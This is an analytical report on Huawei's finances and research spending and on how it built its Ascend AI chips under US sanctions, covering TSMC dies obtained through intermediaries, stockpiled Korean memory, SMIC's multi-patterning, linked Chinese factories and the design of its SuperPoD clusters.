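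The sale of Honor also makes the profit figures misleading. The record profit of 2021 came largely from selling businesses, chiefly Honor. In 2023 Huawei recorded a further gain of 55.9 billion yuan, mostly from the same sale, as a change in the value of financial instruments. Without it, operating profit that year would have been about 48.5 billion yuan rather than the reported 104.4 billion. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, reported that net profit fell by 28% in 2024 partly because the gain did not recur. But the business itself was improving, as operating profit in 2024 was 79.4 billion yuan, over 60% more than the 2023 figure without the gain.

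The worst year was 2022, when profit no longer included a large gain from Honor. Net profit fell to 35.6 billion yuan, and operations brought in only 17.8 billion in cash, compared with 91.4 billion in 2019. But Huawei ended the year with 373 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments. A company with smaller reserves might have had to lay off its engineers.

### The phone of August 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without the usual launch event. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary in charge of the export controls, was visiting China that week. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process.

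SMIC did this without EUV machines, using older machines to print fine patterns by splitting one layer into several patterns and printing them in turn. Each extra pass costs money and leads to more faulty chips, because it has to line up with the others. Raimondo told Congress in September that she had no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers.

The processor was an achievement, but it was one generation behind the chip Huawei had lost. TSMC had made that chip on a 5-nanometre process for the Mate 40, released in October 2020. Huawei got its Chinese replacement after three years of work and enormous expense.

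Chinese buyers wanted Huawei's phones anyway. Consumer revenue rose by 38% in 2024, to 339 billion yuan, and accounted for about 60% of Huawei's growth that year. Not all of the increase came from phones, since the same division sells tablets, watches and some cars.

Fortune (2025) described Huawei as "thriving" when its chairman announced the 2024 revenue. The company had recovered well, though its 2024 sales were still 3% below those of 2020 in yuan and about 14% below in dollars. Revenue in 2025 was the second highest in the company's history, according to *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Growth slowed to 2% that year.

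Huawei's revenue recovered, but more of it came from China, which supplied 71% of sales in 2024, up from 52% in 2018. Sales outside China fell from about 349 billion yuan to 247 billion over the same period. If Ren's phrase "our own country" refers to customers, it describes a loss as much as a gain, since China's share grew partly because Huawei sold less elsewhere.

### The research budget

Huawei did not cut its research and development (R&D) spending when its sales fell sharply. The table shows this spending, taken from the company's annual reports and 2025 results and converted into dollars at year-end exchange rates.

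| Year | R&D (billion yuan) | Share of revenue | R&D (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 101.5 | 14.1% | 14.8 |
| 2019 | 131.7 | 15.3% | 18.9 |
| 2020 | 141.9 | 15.9% | 21.8 |
| 2021 | 142.7 | 22.4% | 22.4 |
| 2022 | 161.5 | 25.1% | 23.2 |
| 2023 | 164.7 | 23.4% | 23.2 |
| 2024 | 179.7 | 20.8% | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 192.3 | 21.8% | 27.5 |

In Huawei's 2021 annual report, Guo Ping wrote, "The harder things get, the more we invest in the future." Research spending rose by only about 0.5% that year, and its share of revenue jumped from 15.9% to 22.4% because revenue fell. His claim fits 2022 much better. Research spending rose by 13% that year while revenue stayed flat, and it came to more than four times net profit.

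Huawei spent some of this money recovering capabilities it had before the sanctions. Ren said in early 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese ones and redesigned some 4,000 circuit boards over three years. Redesigning a working board around a different chip counts as research and development in the accounts, and the engineers may learn a lot from it, but the customer may see no improvement. Before the sanctions, Huawei also benefited from its American suppliers' research because it could buy the products they developed. Its larger research budget under sanctions therefore does not show how much faster it is advancing.

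### Checking the US$27 billion

The Times figure of more than US$27 billion a year is right for 2025. Huawei reported 192.3 billion yuan and a year-end rate of 6.9906 yuan to the dollar:

192.3 ÷ 6.9906 = 27.5

The version of Huawei's announcement on the business news site Zawya gives the same figure, US$27.5 billion. Other exchange rates produce slightly different figures, such as the US$27.9 billion in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025*.

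The exchange rate also makes the latest increase look bigger. Spending rose by 12% in dollars between 2024 and 2025, but by 7% in yuan, the currency in which Huawei pays most of its engineers. At the exchange rate for the end of 2024, the 2025 budget would be US$26.4 billion, below the "more than $27 billion" that the Times reported.

Huawei spent about one and a half times as much on research in 2025 as Nvidia did in its closest matching financial year, to January 2026. Nvidia spent about US$18.5 billion that year. A year earlier Huawei had spent almost twice as much as Nvidia, US$24.6 billion to US$12.9 billion. Nvidia is catching up quickly, and it spends less than a tenth of its revenue on research, so it could afford far more.

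This comparison makes Huawei look much stronger in AI than it is. Nvidia's research also covers games, cars and robots, but most of it builds on one family of processors and their software. Huawei's US$27.5 billion covers mobile and fixed networks, phones, an operating system, cloud services, driving systems, solar and charging equipment, and the chips for all of these. Huawei would have to spend two-thirds of its research budget on AI chips to match Nvidia's whole research budget.

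Huawei does not publish what it spends on AI or on Ascend. Its 2024 accounts do not break down research spending by business. They break down revenue among five main businesses, but sales of Ascend hardware fall mainly within the largest, ICT infrastructure, which also includes telecoms equipment, storage and ordinary servers.

Even Huawei might find it difficult to divide its research spending cleanly. Xu Zhijun described how the company organises research in a November 2026 article for Time magazine, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 translated in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026). In 2011 Huawei brought its research teams together in the 2012 Laboratories, named after a disaster film. The company pays part of the laboratories' costs and its individual businesses pay the rest. Xu wrote that Huawei's 5G technology, driving systems and Ascend came out of these laboratories. They began working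 on AI in 2016, three years before the US added Huawei to the Entity List.

Some of the money Huawei spends on research for networks and phones also helps its AI business, and an AI budget would not include it. Huawei learned a lot about connecting thousands of chips from decades of moving data between telephone exchanges, and engineers who have learned to design phone processors for SMIC's factories can use that experience on Ascend. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the spending helps AI.

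Wages also complicate the comparison in dollars. Xu put Huawei's research staff at 110,000, while Nvidia had about 27,000 in early 2025. On the 2024 figures, Huawei spent roughly US$225,000 per researcher and Nvidia about US$475,000. A dollar buys more engineering time at Huawei, which narrows the gap created by its wider range of products. But staff are only part of the cost of developing a chip, and lower wages don't help Huawei get the machines or foundry services that sanctions prevent it from buying.

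### What the state contributed

In 2023 Huawei recorded 7.3 billion yuan in government grants, mostly for research projects, equal to 4.4% of its research spending. In 2024 it recorded 5.7 billion yuan (about US$780 million), equal to 3.2%. Grants fell by 22% in 2024 while research spending rose by 9%, so the grants cannot explain the increase in spending.

Tax relief probably matters more than grants. Huawei's income tax for 2024 was 8.3 billion yuan on a pre-tax profit of 70.9 billion, a rate of about 12%. At China's standard rate of 25%, it would have been 17.7 billion, and the difference of 9.4 billion is well above the grants for that year. China taxes approved high-technology companies at 15% and lets companies deduct qualifying research costs twice over, which favours companies with heavy research spending like Huawei's. Other items in the accounts may explain part of the difference.

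Grants and tax relief together might therefore have covered about 8% of the research budget in 2024. Customers paid for most of the rest, and many of the largest customers, such as China's telephone companies, are state-owned. After 2020 Huawei also needed Chinese factories more than grants, but its accounts cover only Huawei and the companies it controls. Public money for an independent factory that makes Huawei's chips would appear in that factory's accounts.

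## 2023 to 2025: the first Ascend chips in volume and a Chinese supply chain

Huawei began shipping Ascend chips in large numbers in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put output at 507,000 chips that year and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025. Many of these chips contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, although American rules since 2020 had aimed to stop Huawei from getting either.

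### Two dies in one package

Most of the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, and about four-fifths of those it shipped in 2025 were 910Cs. Huawei makes the 910C by joining two 910B processor dies in one package. A die is a piece of silicon cut from the wafer on which a factory prints chips.

The 910C's processor consists of two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The largest die a factory can print is about 850 square millimetres, so no factory could have made the processor in one piece. The packaging plant mounts both dies and the memory stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring carries data between them. Nvidia also joins two large dies in its Blackwell chips, so the design is not in itself a sign of weakness.

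However, packaging can ruin good parts. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step, according to a summary by TrendForce. At that rate, 2 million dies would yield 750,000 finished chips instead of a million.

A finished 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. Researchers at the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek concluded that it performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

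### Processors from Taiwan

TechInsights, the Canadian company that took apart the Mate 60 Pro, also examined the 910C and announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers. The teardowns are strong evidence about the chips examined, but they cannot establish what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts.

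TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, so Huawei needed another company to place them. American officials suspected Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) listed Sophgo and related companies, partly because they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Three months earlier, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) of SemiAnalysis had written in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained thousands of TSMC wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design companies because TSMC did not check its customers carefully enough. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

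Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis later put the total at more than 2.9 million.

Even the lower figure is large compared with what Huawei shipped. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies, one for each 910B and two for each 910C. If packaging ruined a quarter of the dies, 2.9 million from TSMC would still have covered every Ascend chip shipped in those two years. Those shipments are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, and SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

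In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described TSMC's supply of dies as small compared with SMIC's production of the 910B, but by September 2025 it thought Huawei's output would have been much lower without TSMC's dies.

The United States responded with a rule requiring foundries to check more carefully who is ordering advanced chips. Officials were also considering a US$1 billion fine for TSMC, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress. China put TechInsights on its list of "unreliable entities" for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei-designed chips through a third party, as American Affairs notes.

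### Memory from South Korea

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. Its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to a summary of press coverage in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. This is compatible with the teardown, because until the end of 2024 a Korean company could legally sell HBM to a Chinese buyer not on the Entity List, unless it knew the memory was for Huawei. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*, industry sources told CSIS that shell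 companies had brought in at least a year's supply.

The buyers also had months of warning. Bloomberg reported the American plan to restrict HBM in August 2024, and the US government announced the controls on 2 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave companies until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in December, more than half of the stockpile.

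The new rule required a licence for memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of their area. It also applied to manufacturers outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Some HBM still reached China. SemiAnalysis described how two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-working chips with HBM attached, presumably so that someone could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this trade stopped after it publicised the scheme, though other smuggling may have continued.

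### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips

To make one layer of a chip, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the areas the film no longer protects. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose shortest wavelength is 193 nanometres. These machines cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, but the finest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip need lines about 40 nanometres apart.

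SMIC gets round this by patterning the same layer more than once, as it did for the Mate 60 Pro's processor. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second set is a few nanometres out of place, neighbouring lines may touch or leave too little room for the next layer. Some layers need more than two rounds, and each round adds cost and another chance of a defect. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018 but has since moved to EUV.

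Large dies suffer most, because one defect in the wrong place can spoil a whole die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them is:

working share = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

If there were one defect for every ten square centimetres, about 90% of phone processors measuring 100 square millimetres would work, but only 51% of the 910C's dies. If extra patterning doubled the defects, those shares would fall to 82% and 26%. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The lower yield of large dies helps to explain why SMIC devoted a fairly small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend. Patel and colleagues say that phone processors made better business sense.

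SMIC's method still relies on foreign suppliers. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, reported for Bloomberg that SMIC had used American equipment to make Huawei's advanced phone chip. In 2025, the Dutch company ASML could still legally sell China a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, even for use in some SMIC plants. SemiAnalysis also found an overhead track that could carry wafers between two SMIC plants, one on the Entity List and the other free to import equipment.

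CSIS expected Huawei and SMIC to remain at 7 nanometres, or perhaps a flawed 5-nanometre process, for many years without EUV. Its *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes ASML's chief executive, who thought the ban on EUV sales would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. SMIC has made some progress since. A later teardown, mentioned in TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*, found a newer SMIC process, N+3, in the phone processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max.

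### Why memory became the bottleneck

SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, so 45,000 wafers a month could hold about 43 million dies a year. If SMIC gave Ascend a tenth of that capacity and only a quarter of the dies worked, Huawei would still get more than a million good dies, enough for about 540,000 910Cs at two each, before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis overstates output when it says that 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of dies a month, because at 80 dies to a wafer the maximum is 1.6 million.

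SemiAnalysis concluded from these estimates that memory was the bottleneck. It thought SMIC could supply dies for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, but it forecast shipments of only 805,000 Ascend chips because Huawei would not have enough HBM for the rest. Slower memory was available, but SemiAnalysis considered it unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale.

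China's HBM industry was only starting. To make HBM, a factory thins ordinary memory dies, makes thousands of vertical connections through them, and stacks and bonds them with the connections precisely aligned. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, had shipped little HBM and did not yet have the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's 2026 output to be enough for at most 300,000 910Cs. The United States had not put CXMT on the Entity List, which SemiAnalysis considered a serious mistake.

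In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that China also saw HBM as the bottleneck. That seems a fair reading, although Beijing may also have chosen HBM because it thought Washington might agree.

The figures for the stockpile are not quite consistent. The 910Cs forecast for 2025 needed about 5.2 million stacks, and the 910Bs of both years, with half as much memory each, needed about 2.6 million more. That leaves some 5 million of the 13 million, yet SemiAnalysis expected China to run out by the end of 2025. Other Chinese chipmakers may have used some of the remainder, and packaging failures must have wasted some. Epoch AI thinks part of the stock lasted into 2026. SemiAnalysis may have been wrong about the date, but the stock was finite, and China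 had no domestic source that could replace it quickly.

### The factories linked to Huawei

Huawei's long-term answer seems to be a supply chain inside China, and several reports since 2023 have claimed that it secretly runs much of one. Bloomberg first reported the claim after seeing a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* reported that the presentation described five plants, including one belonging to the memory maker SwaySure. The association thought Huawei had bought at least two of them and was building three. Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network* reported that the association also estimated that the state was giving Huawei US$30 billion. Later articles repeat this figure, so they are not independent evidence for it.

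In its October 2024 study, SemiAnalysis estimated that the network would spend US$7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It used satellite images to show unlisted companies building beside listed ones. Pengjin, for instance, could import almost any advanced machine, and its new plant was across the street from PXW, a listed company that makes advanced processors. SemiAnalysis inferred that the plants would share machines, but the images show only that they are neighbours.

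The US government made a more cautious claim. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added ten companies because they posed "a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced chips in China. That wording does not establish that Huawei owns or runs any of them. The ten included SwaySure, the chipmakers Pengxinxu and Si'En, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines. The bureau extended the licence requirement for SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En to certain foreign-made equipment.

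The Financial Times provided the most direct evidence in May 2025. Its reporters visited the area around three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, obtained satellite images and spoke to people familiar with the project. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, they described Huawei as the key player behind all three. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, Huawei runs one, the 7-nanometre line that TrendForce also described, and SiCarrier and SwaySure run the others. Huawei's plant was still at least a year from full operation, partly because it planned to rely on untested Chinese machines.

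The claim of at least 11 plants comes from The Elec, a South Korean trade publication. Tsai and Li relayed it in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* for the Taiwanese technology news site DIGITIMES. The Elec named seven companies that, according to unnamed industry insiders, everyone in the business regarded as Huawei's. The count is loose, since Tsai and Li's account gives nine plants to three of the companies and another three to SwaySure, which already makes 12. Their account also includes the claim that at least five plants can go below 7 nanometres, which is hard to believe because SMIC, with far more experience, was struggling to make large dies at 7.

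The same figure, 140,000 wafers a month, appeared in July 2026 as the planned capacity in one version of a story that Huawei was building memory plants with SwaySure. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* took the story from another site, Blocks & Files, which drew on media reports and analysts' posts. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* points out that many of the technical details came from a single account on X. Nobody has independently confirmed the project, and although many articles have covered it, the reporting is much weaker than the Financial Times's work on Guanlan.

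Huawei has denied operating a network of state-backed chip plants. It has also denied any affiliation with SiCarrier.

The companies' formal owners are mostly local governments. SwaySure started in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan of registered capital, all of it controlled by Shenzhen's state asset system, according to EqualOcean. It hired Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida. A Shenzhen state investment company also owns PXW and two others in the group, Tsai and Li report, while the city of Qingdao oversees Si'En.

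Huawei's denial could therefore be correct about ownership even if the plants exist mainly to supply it. Whom the plants supply matters more to Huawei's position as a national champion than who owns them, because a city that builds factories for one company's needs is giving it far more support than the grants in Huawei's accounts show. The evidence makes it likely that the Guanlan plants exist mainly to supply Huawei, but nobody has shown this for all 11 plants.

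Huawei's influence over its suppliers is easier to establish. Its investment arm, Hubble, had invested in at least 79 companies by mid-2023. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, looked at Chinese chip suppliers that hide the names of their biggest customers. One of them, MaxOne, for three years made more than a third of its sales to a "world-renowned chip design company". Kharon's evidence suggests this was Huawei.

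Huawei is also helping China replace ASML, the Financial Times reported in 2026. It has invested across the lithography equipment industry and is helping suppliers get their machines into Chinese factories, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. SMIC was testing a 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier spin-off, and using repeated patterning to reach 7 nanometres with it. The machine's projection lenses came from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such optics only to ASML.

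### Ren's interview of June 2025

Ren's June 2025 interview appeared on the front page of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The reporters asked about US officials' warning the previous month that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls, because TSMC had almost certainly made them under false pretences. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025), an annotated translation, notes that one Chinese data-centre company had already stopped a small order.

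Ren replied that "the US has exaggerated Huawei's achievements" and that Huawei was not yet so formidable. He admitted in the same interview that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones. If anything, this understated the gap, because the 910C did not match Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia had already moved from the H100 to Blackwell. Ren did not mention where the 910C's dies came from.

He said Huawei's remedy was to use "mathematics to compensate for physics", and groups of chips to make up for weak individual ones. Better algorithms can get more work out of a given chip, and a fast network can make many chips behave more like one. Later in the interview he said that stacking and clustering already gave results as good as the state of the art. Schneider thought this contradicted the earlier admission, but both statements can be true, because a large enough group of weaker chips can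 match a smaller group of strong ones. The approach does require more chips for the same work, and Huawei was short of the memory needed to make them.

Ren also had reasons to be modest. Schneider suggests that Huawei and Beijing wanted Washington to think that relaxing its controls would do it little harm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an incentive to present Huawei as strong, because that supported his case for selling more chips to China. The evidence on the 910C mostly supports Ren's modest assessment.

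Ren said Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan a year on research, including some 60 billion on basic research, for which it set no performance targets. He warned that without basic research, China would never catch up with the United States.

### The three-year plan

On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) announced Huawei's next AI chips. Gordon (2025), in *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*, reported that the Ascend 950PR was planned for early 2026, the 950DT for the end of 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. Xu also presented the SuperPoD systems, which link thousands of these chips.

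Xu said that all the new chips would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) designed by Huawei. SemiAnalysis had published its warning about a memory shortage ten days earlier. The plan addressed that shortage directly, but Huawei still needed a factory to make the memory dies and stack them. CXMT had barely begun to produce HBM, and Huawei was promising the first of the new chips within about six months.

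## 2026: the Ascend 950 and systems of thousands of chips

Huawei met the first deadline in its three-year plan. The Ascend 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but it probably does not contain the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had promised. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, partly because a purported image of the chip shows the memory modules sitting too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but half the bandwidth.

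### Two chips from one die

Xu (2025) described two versions of the 950 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the speech that launched the plan. Both use the same processor design and can do 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) with eight-bit numbers and 2 petaflops with four-bit numbers. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and reads them at 4 terabytes a second.

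The two versions suit different stages of inference. A model first reads the user's prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one word at a time (decode).

A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each would fit on either chip. Processing each word takes about two operations per parameter, so a prompt of 4,000 words takes 800 trillion operations, or 0.8 seconds at 1 petaflop. The chip can process all the words of the prompt together, so it reads the parameters only once. That takes about 0.06 seconds on the 950PR and 0.025 on the 950DT. Both times are short compared with the 0.8 seconds of computation, so the 950PR's slower memory makes almost no difference.

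Each word of an answer depends on the one before, so the chip must read the model's parameters 500 times to write 500 words. That takes about 31 seconds on the 950PR and 12.5 seconds on the 950DT. Fast memory helps far more with answers than with prompts, even when one reading serves many users.

Xu presented the split as a response to customers' different needs, and it makes engineering sense. DeepSeek was already running the two stages on separate groups of Nvidia chips, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Nvidia also sells a chip very similar to the 950PR, the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same four-bit speed and memory bandwidth.

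The timing suggests that a shortage of HBM mattered too. At the start of 2026 the Chinese memory maker CXMT made little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch AI infers that Huawei used the memory it could get for the prompt chip and kept its HBM for the 950DT, which it scheduled for the end of the year. Huawei also lists a 950DT with only 96 gigabytes and the same bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this version uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce the shorter stacks.

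The shortage continued into September, when The Straits Times reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in tight supply.

Huawei also made the two processor dies smaller, about 400 square millimetres each instead of the 910C's 665. Epoch AI attributes the change to yield, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC. At an illustrative defect rate, 45% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 26% of the 910C's. A wafer also fits about 143 of the smaller dies instead of 80 of the 910C's, so SMIC would get about 64 working dies per wafer instead of 21.

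Because its die is smaller, the Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. Efficiency figures from Zuo and colleagues imply that the 910C can do about 1.5 petaflops with eight-bit whole numbers, compared with the 950's 1 petaflop in the eight-bit formats that Huawei advertises. But the 950 adds support for four-bit numbers, which let an operator store a model in half the space, and its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast.

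### The case for joining weaker chips

In the 2025 speech, Xu admitted that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time. Huawei therefore had to get its computing power by connecting more chips made on the nodes available to it. It began research on UnifiedBus, the network that connects them, in 2019.

Seven 2-petaflop chips are, on paper, slightly faster together than one Nvidia B300, which runs at 13.5 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic. Whether they are faster in practice depends on how quickly they can exchange results over the network.

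Mixture-of-experts models, a popular kind, suit a large group of chips. Each contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, choosing eight of 256 experts in each layer. With enough chips, an operator can give each die a single expert, so that each die has fewer parameters to read. The dies must then communicate a great deal, though most of the messages are tiny.

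### What Huawei measured

Huawei's strongest published evidence comes from CloudMatrix 384, its 2025 system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. The system fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for switches. Any chip can reach any other at close to full speed, and Zuo and colleagues report a bandwidth loss of under 3% between machines.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. The table compares their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

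| Chip and software | Reading the prompt | Producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, the open-source program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C achieved about 90% of the H100's output in both stages, although its rated eight-bit speed is only about three-quarters of the H100's. DeepSeek's researchers had put the 910C at about 60% of an H100. The higher result supports Huawei's claim that good networking and software can make up for some of a chip's weakness.

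The comparison is limited because Huawei's engineers tuned the software for one model and compared their own results with figures others had published, under slightly different conditions. The answer-stage figures for both the 910C and the H100 also rely on a shortcut in which the model guesses a token ahead, and they assume that 70% of the guesses are right.

Output per chip also depended on how fast each user was served. Each chip reached 1,943 tokens a second by serving 96 requests at once, which gave each user about 20 tokens a second. When Zuo and colleagues required about 67 tokens a second for each user, output per chip fell to 538 tokens a second.

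The network performed well. Sending tokens to experts spread over 256 dies took 152 microseconds, against 194 on H800s, and collecting the results took 149 microseconds, against 360. But the H800s communicated over a conventional network between servers, so this test does not compare Huawei's network with the one inside Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Huawei's bandwidth for sending tokens fell by about a quarter as the group grew from eight dies to 256, far fewer than the more than 16,000 that a full Ascend 950 SuperPoD would have. The engineers called the drop a scalability bottleneck in their software.

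### From 64 chips to 8,192

Huawei could not simply enlarge CloudMatrix 384, because a network in which thousands of chips can all communicate at full speed needs an enormous number of switches and optical links. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative, which gives nearby chips more bandwidth than distant ones.

The smallest unit is a rack of eight boards with eight chips each. Each chip links directly to the other seven on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. Data can reach any other chip in the rack through one intermediate chip.

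Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid form a group of 1,024 chips. Each rack links directly to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. Large switches join eight of these groups into a SuperPoD of 8,192 chips.

The design relies on most traffic staying local. Liao and colleagues found that about 97% of the traffic in training a Huawei model with 2 trillion parameters came from splitting individual layers and long texts among chips. Engineers can usually keep that traffic within a small group of neighbouring chips. The design therefore assigns only 16 of each chip's 72 communication lanes to links between racks by default.

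In simulations, wiring the racks this way gave 93% to 96% of the training speed of a fully switched network. The whole design used 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. Huawei's engineers checked their simulator against prototype hardware, but they did not train a model on 8,192 chips, and the cost estimates use Huawei's internal prices.

The 950 SuperPoD may also differ from the published design. Liao and colleagues save money by using electrical cables between neighbouring racks, but Xu said that optical links would join all the SuperPoD's cabinets. The published estimates of cost and reliability may therefore not apply to the product.

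### A SuperPoD against an Nvidia rack

Nvidia joins 72 B300 chips in one rack. Each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others and receive as much, even when all 72 do so at once. A programmer can therefore place work on any chip in the rack without worrying about distance. Beyond the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest communication within the rack.

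Huawei's equivalent figure for the 950 is about 1,000 gigabytes a second in each direction, but Epoch AI points out that this is only what each chip can put into the network. Data for a distant chip may have to pass through several shared links, any of which can be congested. Huawei has not published the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other), which would show how serious the problem is.

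On paper the SuperPoD looks far more powerful than Nvidia's rack. At four-bit precision:

8,192 Ascend 950DTs × 2 petaflops = 16,384 petaflops, or about 16.4 exaflops

72 Nvidia B300s × 13.5 petaflops = 972 petaflops, or about 0.97 exaflops

The SuperPoD has roughly 17 times the computing power, with about 114 times as many chips. Its lead over Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is smaller. At 35 petaflops a chip, a Rubin rack has about 2.5 exaflops, and the SuperPoD has 6.5 times as much.

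These ratios compare two products of very different sizes. A customer who wants 16.4 exaflops from Nvidia can buy 17 racks, with slower links between them, while Huawei's system fills 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. The 17-fold lead is in how much computing Huawei proposes to put on one fast network, and does not mean that Huawei can supply more computing than Nvidia.

Huawei is also at a disadvantage on cost. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about US$20,000 and a B300 about US$40,000. At those prices, the chips for a SuperPoD would cost US$164 million, while B300s with the same total four-bit speed would cost about US$49 million. The SuperPoD would have more than three times the memory bandwidth of those B300s, however, which is valuable for producing answers. The price difference may also matter little to Chinese companies that cannot buy B300s.

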